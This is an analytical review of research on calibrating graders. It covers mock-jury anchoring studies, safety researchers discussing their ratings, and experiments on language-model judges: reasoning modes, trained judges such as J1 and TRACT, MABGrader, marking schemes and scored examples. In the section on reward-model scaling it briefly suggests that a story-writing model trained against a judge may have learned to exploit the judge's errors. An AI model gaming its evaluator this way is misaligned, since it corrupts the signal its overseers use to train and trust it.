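The effect on the level of awards depends on how one measures it. When the earlier awards were typical, the median award didn't change in either case in either trial. In the first trial, the median for punitive damages was $1 million with and without guidance. The ordinary mean mostly fell, as one would expect when huge awards become rarer. But the mean of the logarithms, which gives small and medium awards more weight, rose for both cases in the first trial. Bavli and Mozer suggest that the highest award on a list may lead jurors to award more.

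Misleading lists of earlier awards shifted the level of jurors' own awards in the direction of the error. Jurors who saw low awards gave less than those who saw typical ones, and in the second trial, where the misleading lists were about three times too high, jurors gave more. In the first trial, guidance with a narrow range also pulled the level further than guidance with a wide range and the same middle value. This is a sensible use of the information, because five earlier juries are a better guide when they nearly agree.

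These results come close to the two-panel test from the theory section, in which separate groups learn different standards. People who read the same case gave higher or lower awards depending on which list of earlier awards they saw. Each person received a list at random, so thinking about the case couldn't have produced that difference.

But the trials don't show that jurors learned a scoring convention. Participants saw the sums from earlier cases but none of the facts. Similarly, a grader told that five other essays got 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 could infer a typical mark, but not what earns it without seeing the essays. Each participant also judged only one case, so we can't tell whether they would have given a worse case a higher sum than a milder one or given both a sum near the middle of the list. This may also explain why the average, the range and the list worked about equally well, since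 a juror deciding one case doesn't need to know how much sums rise with severity, which several scored examples would show.

Bavli and Mozer mainly measure accuracy by mean squared error, which reflects both the spread of awards and their overall level. Without guidance, this corresponded to a typical error of about $12 million for punitive damages and $22 million for pain and suffering, even after they reduced the most extreme awards. In the first trial, earlier awards lowered the error in every kind of condition, including those where the earlier awards were far too low. In the second trial, the error also fell throughout, though two of the reductions were not statistically significant.

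A small example of theirs shows how an anchor can be quite wrong and still reduce error overall when people disagree as much as jurors do. Suppose the correct award is $100,000. One group of juries awards $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000, which is right on average. Another awards $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000, which is $5,000 too low on average. The root mean squared error is about $79,000 for the first group and $6,300 for the second.

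A model grader may gain less from an anchor than people do. Five runs of the same model on the same essay usually disagree far less than five strangers do about a lawsuit. A bad anchor then has less random variation to remove, so the error it adds to the average score matters more.

The measure also depends on Bavli and Mozer's estimate of the correct award, which is the median award of people who had no guidance. This is a cautious choice for their purpose because it counts any movement away from that median as harm. But it also means that the trials could never show an anchor correcting a wrong level, since the unguided median is correct by definition. If ordinary jurors are too generous, the awards counted as too low might have been an improvement.

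Mark Geistfeld, a legal scholar whom Bavli and Mozer quote, had similarly objected that if past awards were arbitrary, using them as a guide may ensure only that like cases receive equally inappropriate sums. The trials answer part of this objection by showing that jurors become more consistent, but they can't show that the shared standard is a good one.

Seeing earlier awards may also have changed how much people thought. Bavli and Mozer invited participants to explain their awards, and 78% of those given earlier awards as guidance did so, compared with 72% of those without. Bavli and Mozer suggest that seeing these awards may lead jurors to approach the task more analytically. If so, anchors and deliberation are harder to separate than the hypothesis assumes. But willingness to write an explanation is a weak sign of careful thought, and the difference was not significant in the second trial.

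### Safety researchers who discussed their ratings

Unlike juries, which have to agree on a single figure, the raters in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did not need to reach a consensus. Ten AI safety researchers rated proposals for experiments, discussed their ratings in pairs, and then revised them individually. These ratings were the basis for a test on which the best model matched the human labels 60% of the time.

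Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four people rated each set of three from 1 to 5 and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The form defined an overall score of 1 as comparable to typical output from a language model and a 5 as comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. The four raters then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements over five questions. Afterward, all four submitted revised ratings.

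Baig and colleagues then compared each person's preferences between proposals with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not joined the discussion. This is a good design because two people who talk will agree with each other more, and checking them against outsiders shows whether they have moved towards anything that other experts share. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
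|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all ratings before discussion with only the confident ratings after it. Across all ratings, agreement fell from 53% to 49%, so discussion on its own did not help. Keeping only the confident ratings from before discussion would have raised agreement from 53% to 59%. The remaining nine points come from the rise in agreement among confident ratings, from 59% before discussion to 68% after it.

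That nine-point difference rests on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. If the comparisons were independent, its standard error would be about eight points, nearly as large as the difference itself. The four-point fall over all ratings is no more certain. The group of people who reported strong confidence may also have changed. Discussion could have improved some judgements, or it could have helped people recognize which of their judgements others would share. The second explanation would fit the fall in agreement at weak and medium confidence, and that recognition would still be useful to someone who can do without the uncertain ratings.

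Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems, which account for about a third of cases. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from raters weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. This last cause is the closest to a difference in scoring convention. Two people can settle that difference between themselves, but they can't learn from their conversation how the other pair will settle it.

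The main comparison can't detect a shifted scale, because it uses only which of two proposals a person scored higher. A second comparison gives a rough indication of differences in scale. For proposals that answered different questions, Baig and colleagues often had to compare scores from two different people, so a generous rater could change which proposal came out ahead. Among confident ratings after discussion, agreement was 64% for these pairs and 68% for proposals that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues think that differences in how people use the scale slightly lowered their estimate of human agreement. The four-point drop is consistent with that, but it is much smaller than the disagreement that remains when one person scores both proposals. These raters mostly disagreed about the proposals themselves, so better anchors for the scale would have removed only a small part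 of the disagreement.

### From a conversation to a model reasoning alone

Jurors can learn from each other's figures how other people convert conduct into dollars, and a jury could in principle use all twelve figures to estimate a typical scale. A model that reasons alone about one essay has only its own scale. Mock juries had this advantage and still failed to produce steadier awards, which counts against the idea that a lone grader could find the right scale by reasoning.

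But unlike a lone grader, a juror may defer to a confident speaker or go along with the majority, and the severity shift apparently comes from what persuades people in an argument. Several models debating a verdict resemble a jury more closely than a lone grader does, especially if they are different models with different scales. The mock-jury results are a reason to check whether debate shifts their average score, even when the models end up agreeing.

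A written chain of reasoning might still show a similar rhetorical asymmetry. If a model finds it easier to list an essay's faults than its merits, longer reasoning would lower its scores, just as one-sided arguments raised the juries' awards. Most graders also use a bounded scale, such as 1 to 10, so the mock juries' punishment ratings, which moved towards the ends of their scale, may be a better guide than their dollar awards. If a model's scores bunch between 6 and 8, a similar change would spread them out but might not correct their average.

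Conversation also differs from solitary thought because a partner can catch mistakes. When one safety researcher misread a proposal, a partner who had read it correctly could point this out, whereas a model that rereads its own work may notice the mistake or repeat it. None of these experiments had people think longer on their own before giving a number, which is what a model does at a higher reasoning setting. The closest human evidence is still Cesare and Dickinson's thinking-aloud training, which improved students' observation but not their scores.

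Discussion may be more useful when people have a standard to discuss. Hartog's students seemed to benefit from discussing their ratings after they received expert scores. The jurors had no such scores, and the safety researchers had only descriptions of the two ends of their scale. No experiment described here gave some groups comparison cases, others time to deliberate, and others both, so we can't tell from the human evidence whether deliberation helps jurors use an anchor better.

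## Experiments that change only how much a model reasons

Experimenters can control a model's deliberation more tightly than a jury's. They can have a model score the same essay twice, once after explaining its reasoning and once immediately, or they can switch a built-in thinking mode on and off. If the scoring model from the theory section is right, extra reasoning should mostly improve the order of the scores and leave their average unchanged.

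### How an explanation narrows the score distribution

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. The score is usually the most likely number, but it can also be the mean of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with and without the model writing a brief explanation first. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of paired responses with one response in each pair known to be better.

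The explanation made the distributions much narrower. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.103 of the scale's length without an explanation and 0.039 with one, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the nine-point scale used. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses the uncertainty it started with.

That uncertainty can be useful. Suppose a model is about to score two essays, one slightly better than the other, with these probabilities:

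| | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better essay | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7.2 |
| Worse essay | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6.8 |

The most likely score is 7 for both essays, so comparing those scores gives a tie, but the better essay has the higher mean. Now suppose the model explains itself first, and each explanation it might write puts nearly all the probability on one score, with the scores occurring in the same proportions as before. Taking the mean after a single explanation then no longer helps. The better essay gets the higher score 45% of the time, the worse essay does 13% of the time, and the rest are ties. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy is 66%, while comparing the original means gives the right answer every time.

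This kind of distribution describes the model's uncertainty about one essay, whereas the narrow spread discussed earlier describes how close its scores for different essays are. A narrower distribution also doesn't affect the level of the scores. Both essays get about a 7 with or without the explanation, even if the teachers would give them a 4.

When Wang and colleagues used the mean score, grading without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Each comparison covered one model, one scoring format and one test category. For single responses from RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean score, but only 1.4 with the most likely score. Almost all of this gain came from the small models. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 72.7% to 79.3%, while GPT-4o improved from 87.4% to 88.0%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o did slightly better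 with the explanation.

The exception was pairwise ranking, where the model names the better response instead of scoring it. All three small models were more accurate on both test sets when they wrote an explanation first. Without one, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the uncertainty it removes. Explanations made GPT-4o less accurate on RewardBench but more accurate on MT-Bench. When GPT-4o had to rank a whole list of responses, it did better by writing the ranking directly than by comparing every pair first (69.9% against 62.4% on the RM-Bench test).

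*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a compromise in which a judge gives its verdict in the first word and reasons only if its confidence in that word is low.

These results come from 2024 models that had no special training in long reasoning, and Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt for each format. The results are good evidence that a short explanation can discard useful information, but weaker evidence about models that reason for thousands of words.

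### Telling better work from worse

The effect of step-by-step prompts also varies widely between tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared models with human raters on 20 datasets, ranging from translation quality to toxic language. In their standard prompts, they repeated the human raters' instructions and told the model not to explain its answer. In their reasoning prompts, they told nine of the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, to think step by step and allowed them up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

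In Bavaresco and colleagues' experiments, reasoning did not reliably improve models' agreement with people. Llama-3.1-70B's kappa doubled from 0.46 to 0.92 on an adversarial test of instruction-following, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.59 to 0.29 on classifying the reasoning in worked solutions to school maths problems. Both tasks seem to need careful reading, so it would have been hard to predict which one would benefit. The researchers replaced unusable answers with random ones, so some of the changes may reflect how often a model answered in the required form. For graded ratings they used Spearman's correlation, which would not show whether reasoning made the ratings higher or lower overall.

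Results are better for newer models with a thinking mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of models such as the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The thinking versions were more accurate and more robust to various biases, and better prompts for the non-thinking versions did not close the gap. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that thinking helped more with verifiable reasoning than with open-ended work. It also helped small models more than large ones, for which it offered little benefit and may have amplified biases.

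Reasoning looks most useful in judges trained to reason. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many lines of reasoning and is rewarded for those that end in the right verdict. This requires pairs of responses with a known winner, so they made 22,000 pairs. For chat questions, the worse response answered a distorted version of the question, and for maths problems it had the wrong final answer. The table compares the larger of their two judges with Llama-3.3-70B, the model they started from.

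| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | J1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' preferences | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Verifiably correct answers | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and style biases) | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench (difficult pairs)* | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval (instructions with several constraints)* | 52.2% | 69.3% |

*The judge must choose correctly with the responses in either order.

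These are large gains in discrimination, with one exception. J1 was hardly better than the original model at predicting which answer chatbot users would prefer, although the smaller, eight-billion-parameter judge gained 3.9 points on this test. Training on clear-cut winners seems to improve a judge's ability to find mistakes more than its ability to predict what people prefer.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because J1, unlike the original Llama, was trained on 22,000 pairs. During that training, J1 learned to write its own criteria and reference answer before comparing the responses. Its deliberation therefore partly resembles grading with anchors. A reference answer that the model writes for itself can help it notice an error, but it adds no information about how a particular group of people marks.

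Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They trained judges that answered immediately and judges that reasoned first, using the same Qwen3 models and the same preferences between pairs of short stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on new pairs at all five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, the training method also differed, because the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating correct verdicts.

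Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train models that write stories, and the ranking mostly reversed. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the judge that answered immediately had the better peak performance. When the judge and writer each had four billion parameters, the writer reached an Elo rating (a score computed from wins in pairwise comparisons) of 961 with the immediate judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The writer trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 as training continued.

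One possible reason is that the writer learned to exploit errors that don't show up on a fixed set of stories. But the Elo ratings came from a larger model that answers without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same kind, and a limited follow-up with a different model was inconclusive. The result is a reason not to assume that a judge's accuracy on old work will carry over to new work, but it doesn't prove that reasoning makes judges worse for training writers.

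### Training a model to reason towards a number

J1 and the story judges learned from preferences. Training a grader on scores raises another problem, because standard training treats the numbers as unrelated words. If the correct score is 1, standard training penalizes probability on 2 as much as probability on 5. A numeric loss fixes this by penalizing the squared distance between the mean of the model's distribution and the correct score.

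Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combined a numeric loss with written reasoning. For each training example, their method minimizes

λ × (mean score after reasoning − correct score)² − log(probability of the reasoning and correct score)

The first part teaches the model to predict a number close to the correct one, the second teaches it to write the explanation, and λ sets the balance between them. Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 100,000 responses that GPT-4 had written and scored from 1 to 5. They also trained versions without reasoning, without the numeric loss, and without either. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with the correct scores on four test sets.

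| | Standard loss | Numeric loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.488 | 0.623 |
| Reasoning | 0.557 | 0.650 |

Reasoning helped with both kinds of loss, but using a numeric loss, which treats the score as a number, helped more. With the numeric loss, most of the benefit of reasoning came from MT-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.555. The correlation didn't change on the test set most like the training data.

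Chiang and colleagues needed an extra step to reach 0.650. When they trained the model on explanations written by GPT-4, the correlation was only 0.556, well below the result with no reasoning. They then had that model write its own explanations, paired these with the correct scores, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on the pairs.

In the first attempt, which failed, the benefit of reasoning depended on who wrote it. On its training examples, the model's typical error was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's explanation and 0.63 when it wrote its own. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized GPT-4's explanations and couldn't generalize to its own. Alternatively, GPT-4's explanations may have revealed the score, which would fit the argument about reasoning traces in the theory section. GPT-4 had also assigned the correct scores, so its explanations could signal its scoring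 convention in a way that the smaller model's could not.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty with video judges in *Think, then Score*. Reasoning improved a judge's accuracy on preferences between videos, but using reinforcement learning for the reasoning and the score together made training unstable, so they separated the two.

GPT-4 assigned the scores in the TRACT experiment, and the main results are correlations. A model trained this way may well learn GPT-4's scale, which a teacher who marks more strictly would have to correct.

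### Consistency

A judge may also change its verdict when the two responses swap places. The original Llama-3.1-8B did this on 44% of the pairs that test for correct answers. After J1 training with both orders of each pair, the figure was 37%, and it fell to 29% when Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the judge only when it was right in both orders. Part of the improvement therefore came from rewarding consistency rather than from reasoning.

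Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores one response at a time from 0 to 10. Such a judge can't be affected by the order of the responses, but it can give both the same score. Ties fell from 25% with the original model to 9% with J1.

Sampling several lines of reasoning is another way to reduce inconsistency. In the example of the two essays, averaging the scores from 32 explanations per essay would put the better one ahead more than 99% of the time, because the average reflects the distribution of scores, which can't be seen from a single explanation. The gains in real experiments were much smaller. Taking the majority verdict of 32 samples raised the larger J1 judge's overall accuracy on the combined tests of user preferences and correct answers from 69.6% to 70.4%, and the smaller one's from 59.8% to 61.3%. Most of the remaining errors were presumably ones that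 the judge makes repeatedly, which voting can't remove. Averaging up to five samples made little difference for Chiang and colleagues' model, although it helped a model trained with the standard loss.

Reasoning may also make different models agree more. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave moral scenarios to five frontier models with thinking on and off. Overall agreement between the models was nearly the same in both modes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 and 0.79). On 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, thinking raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.23, but the increase was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Thinking made three of the models less inconsistent in judgements involving demographics and made none more inconsistent. The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the comparison is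 weak evidence about how much reasoning is enough.

An explanation doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores will match its own preferences. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges wrote detailed explanations but often gave the higher score to a response they didn't choose in a direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most but still did poorly on the harder questions. The paper attributes the mismatch to a poorly calibrated internal scale, which a direct comparison doesn't need.

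### The level of the scores

Most of these experiments measured accuracy on pairs or correlation, so they could not have detected a change in the overall level of scores. J1's training also did not teach the judge where a decent answer belongs on the scale. The version that scores one response at a time was rewarded whenever the better response got the higher score, so scores of 8 and 7 earned the same reward as 3 and 1.

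Reasoning can move a model's cut-off. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model decided whether to approve 34 fictional cases. With no earlier cases to guide it, the model approved 54.4% with thinking off and 25.0% with thinking on. Thinking may have helped it notice problems it otherwise missed, or its arguments may have been one-sided, like the mock jurors'. We can't tell which from the approval rates alone, or whether the model was closer to the right standard with thinking on.

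*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of level. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors designed to lose particular marks. Experts graded the 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7, and agreement between two experts had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

Their method, MABGrader, makes a model argue for every possible grade before choosing one. The model writes eight justifications, one for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair a justification is from 1 to 5, which the method converts to a reward between 0 and 1. Each justification gets one rating, and after that the method always returns to the grade with the highest value of

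average reward + 0.25 × √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the judge has rated that grade. The second term favours grades with few ratings, so that one unlucky rating doesn't eliminate a good candidate. Suppose the leading grades after eight rounds are 5, with a reward of 0.75, and 6, with 0.50. The judge rates the case for a 5 again and this time gives it only 0.25, so its average drops to 0.50. In the tenth round, the 5 has a value of 0.88 and the 6 has 1.04, so the judge next reconsiders the 6. The main experiments used 16 rounds.

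Ospanov and colleagues compared this with single runs and with majority votes over 16 runs, using models that were already reasoning at a high setting. The best majority-vote baseline, a prompt called ProofGrader, had an average kappa of 0.45 across four models, while MABGrader averaged 0.55. The table shows each model's bias in marks and the error that remains after removing it (the square root of the difference between the mean squared error and the squared bias).

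| Model | Bias, one run | Bias, majority of 16 | Bias, MABGrader | Remaining error, majority | Remaining error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.81 | −0.71 | −0.60 | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.14 | +2.21 | +0.20 | 1.78 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.59 | +1.33 | +0.34 | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.02 | +1.89 | −0.98 | 2.32 | 1.91 |

Majority voting barely changed the bias, as the scoring model predicts for a method that only removes random error. The runs were also very similar because Ospanov and colleagues used a setting that limits randomness. MABGrader had a much larger effect. It removed most of the excess generosity of Kimi and Gemini, but it turned Qwen from generous to harsh and did little for DeepSeek.

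MABGrader is a counterexample to the simple claim that deliberation can't correct a scale. A generous grader may never consider why a proof deserves a 2, and MABGrader forces it to. But part of the correction could be accidental. If a model can't identify the fairest of the eight justifications, its choices will scatter across the scale and average about 3.5, which makes any generous grader look less biased. Kimi's results fit this explanation, since its remaining error rose from 1.78 to 2.64 even as its bias nearly vanished. For Gemini and Qwen, both bias and remaining error fell, so the method must have done more than scatter their grades.

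Every prompt in this comparison also included anchors, in the form of a reference solution and a marking scheme that gives the marks for each step, so a grader that reasoned carefully enough could apply the scoring convention. Ospanov and colleagues say that MABGrader does not apply when these are missing. The experiment therefore shows that a certain kind of deliberation can help a model use an anchor, which is compatible with the theory, but it doesn't show that deliberation can replace an anchor.

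MABGrader resembles a debate in which one model argues every side and also acts as judge. Ospanov and colleagues considered a version closer to an ordinary debate, in which the model argues for one grade against another, but it needed many comparisons, and too many of them involved implausible grades. Neither version combines models with different scales, so neither tests the jury-like debate from the previous section.

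In the same study, Ospanov and colleagues also changed the average level of the grades without extra reasoning. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on synthetic solutions with known grades, keeping thinking mode off. When the prompt included the reference solution and marking scheme, training reduced the smaller model's bias on synthetic solutions from +3.23 marks to +0.27 and raised its kappa from 0.02 to 0.35. It reduced the larger model's bias from +1.54 to +0.77. Without these materials, training moved the larger model's bias from −3.40 to +0.21, but its kappa reached only 0.06. The model had learned roughly what grade a typical solution gets but almost nothing about which solutions deserve higher grades.

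## Experiments that add criteria, reference answers or scored examples to a model's prompt

Ospanov and colleagues changed the average level of their graders' marks by retraining the models, but most designers change only the prompt. They can add criteria that specify what counts, a reference answer that shows what a right answer looks like, or scored examples that show how high or low the target raters mark. In theory, only scored examples reveal the raters' scoring convention directly. Criteria and reference answers should mostly help the grader tell better answers from worse ones, unless they come with a rule for turning observations into marks.

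### Criteria

Lail and Markham, of the evaluation company Composo AI, added a one-sentence criterion to GPT-5.4's prompt. For maths questions, they told the model to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. They tested this on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four responses to a question and has to give the best one the highest score. The added sentence raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one score per response, and from 81.5% to 83.6% when they averaged eight scores. With one score per response, the largest gain was in maths, from 61.2% to 73.2%.

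The criterion seems to have helped the model separate good responses from bad ones, as we would expect from information about what counts toward the score. It didn't work by making the scores more consistent, because the model's scores for a given response varied about as much between calls as before.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B a set of science questions with reference answers and marking guidelines, and had it label students' short answers. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time, and kappa was 0.51. With five labels, accuracy fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34. Even with the guidelines and reference answers, the model was generally more lenient than the human labels and often accepted irrelevant answers as partially correct. Deng and colleagues didn't run the model without the guidelines,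 so we can't tell how much they helped.

Even experts who share a rubric can score the same answer very differently. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three Thai bar examiners and 26 models the same 15 exam answers, along with the official marking regulation and a model answer to each question. The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions (alpha of 0.75). On the other, three candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

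The regulation allows at most 1 mark for a correct conclusion with "unusable" reasoning and 7 or 8 marks if the reasoning is "good", but it doesn't specify which description fits a missing citation. Twenty-two of the 26 models gave these answers an average of 5 or more, closer to the two lenient examiners' marks, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. An example answer marked by the strict examiner would have supplied the rule for missing citations, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't test this. Models also don't always use all the levels described to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, even though the regulation has eight tiers.

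### Reference answers and marking schemes

When a question has one right answer, grading mostly means checking whether the response matches it. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of sampled answers to factual questions. Incomplete answers are harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where each legal question had an official answer, a model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of responses. It rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. Qwen was too generous with incomplete answers and this judge was too strict, so a reference answer alone doesn't determine how complete a response must be to pass.

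Human-written references are most useful when the judge couldn't have answered the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that judges did worse on such questions. A small judge with good references agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with model-written references. This fits the information argument from the theory section, because a person's solution can contain something the judge doesn't know.

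An experiment on proof grading most clearly separates how well a model ranks solutions from how well it uses the marking scale. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade solutions to problems from two 2025 mathematical olympiads. The solutions were written by 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Human judges had marked them from 0 to 7, and the researchers removed some of the many that scored 0. Gemini had its largest thinking budget throughout. The basic prompt described each mark in a few words, such as "minor progress" for a 2.

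| What the grader had | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of each mark | 0.63 | 2.32 | 0.36 |
| A reference solution as well | 0.72 | 2.27 | 0.42 |
| A reference solution and a marking scheme | 0.75 | 1.49 | 0.67 |

Giving every solution the average human mark would have produced an error of 1.87. With the basic prompt, Gemini ranked the solutions fairly well but had a larger error than that, partly because it almost never gave a mark below 3. The reference solution improved the ranking but hardly changed the error. The marking scheme barely improved the ranking further, but it cut the error by about a third.

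Gemini, the grader, wrote the marking scheme itself. It grouped the available reference solutions, chose the group closest to the proof, and broke that group's solution into its main steps. It then divided seven points among the steps and marked the proof against them. This process used no human marks, so it was partly deliberation, and the result is weaker support than it appears for the idea that a grader needs a rule for awarding marks.

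Writing out the scheme may have made Gemini apply rough information it already had about how olympiads award marks, instead of marking by impression. More computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because averaging repeated scores didn't consistently improve results in most versions. The separation was also less clear on a second set of 90 solutions, where the reference solution reduced the error from 1.76 to 1.58 as well as improving the ranking, and the marking scheme reduced the error to 1.26.

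Mahdavi and colleagues took the human marks from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the platform's later development, is less favourable about model-written marking schemes. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted schemes for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad from several reference solutions. The researchers had to revise most of the schemes substantially, some because they excluded minor variations on valid approaches. Even after revision, small phrasing problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks.

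MathArena also counters generous judges by taking the lowest of three marks. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each mark a proof, and if their marks are within one point of each other, the lowest becomes the grade. (A bug made the threshold two points in the published run.) If the marks are further apart, each judge gets all three evaluations and marks the proof again, and the lowest new mark becomes the grade. The researchers then reviewed every solution by hand.

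This rule lowers marks according to how much the judges disagree, which may have little to do with how generous they are. If all three give a 5 to a proof that deserves a 3, the grade is still 5. If they give 7, 7 and 6 to a perfect proof, it loses a mark. If the judges' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one mark, the lowest of three marks would average about 0.85 below their typical mark, which is the right correction only if the judges are too generous by about that much.

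### Examples that the grader scored itself

Lail and Markham's experiment with self-scored examples, described in the theory section, does not test whether examples correct a scale. It used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, covering factual accuracy, relevance, maths, precise instructions and safety. For each question, the prompts for scoring the four candidates all included the same example, taken from another question picked at random, usually from the same category. Reasoning was off, but the prompt asked for a short explanation before each score.

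| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score | Accuracy, average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Poor response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

None of the single-score gains exceeds the baseline's 2.1-point margin of error, and the gains nearly disappear when eight scores are averaged.

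GPT-5.4 assigned the example's score itself, so the score carried no information about any human scale. The lack of benefit therefore isn't evidence against using examples scored by humans.

The accuracy measure also would not have detected most changes in the overall level of the scores, because the same example accompanied all four candidates. Suppose the model would have scored them 9, 8, 7 and 7 without an example, and a human-scored example lowered every score by three points. The new scores of 6, 5, 4 and 4 would be much closer to the human scale, but the same candidate would win and the accuracy would not change.

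A shift in scores could affect accuracy by breaking ties, which Lail and Markham count as wrong. If a generous judge gives two good responses a 10, lowering its scores would make room to separate them. With no example, 20.4% of the single-score comparisons were ties. Averaging eight scores cut this to 4.5%, so averaging would also have removed most of this possible benefit. The experiment provides evidence about noise in a judge's scores, but it doesn't settle whether scored examples can calibrate them.

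### Examples with human marks

Essay studies come closer to testing this, because their examples carry marks from human raters. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), adding 12 marked essays to the prompt, two for each score, raised a model's quadratic weighted kappa from 0.566 to 0.717. Dividing the work among several agents without examples raised it only to 0.592. With the examples, the share of essays that received exactly the human score rose less, from 49.1% to 54.0%, so the examples probably helped mainly by reducing large errors.

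Kappa doesn't reveal whether the examples corrected the scale or the order. It is equal to

2 × covariance of the two sets of scores ÷ (variance of model scores + variance of human scores + bias²)

Suppose the model's scores and the human scores have the same spread, and we measure bias in standard deviations. Kappa rises from 0.57 to 0.72 if the correlation stays at 0.75 and the bias falls from 0.8 to 0.3. It rises by the same amount if there is no bias and the correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.72. The published result could therefore reflect either a smaller bias or a higher correlation. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses a more useful standard, under which a model is well aligned only if its kappa is near 1 and its average bias is near 0. It also compares the spread of the model's scores with that of the human scores.

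Other essay results are mixed. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4 came close to the level of agreement between human raters only when it had calibration examples. Even then, it did worse than a conventional scoring model trained on marked essays. In *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025), GPT-4 with a few examples reached a kappa of 0.93 on one question, compared with 0.78 between two human experts, but this is one favourable result out of 12 questions. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) reports no clear difference between plain prompts and prompts that combined examples with step-by-step reasoning.

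Adding more examples doesn't reliably help either. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) selected the marked essays most similar to the one being graded, and including more of them did not raise kappa. This may be because similar essays tend to have similar marks, so they show too little of the scale.

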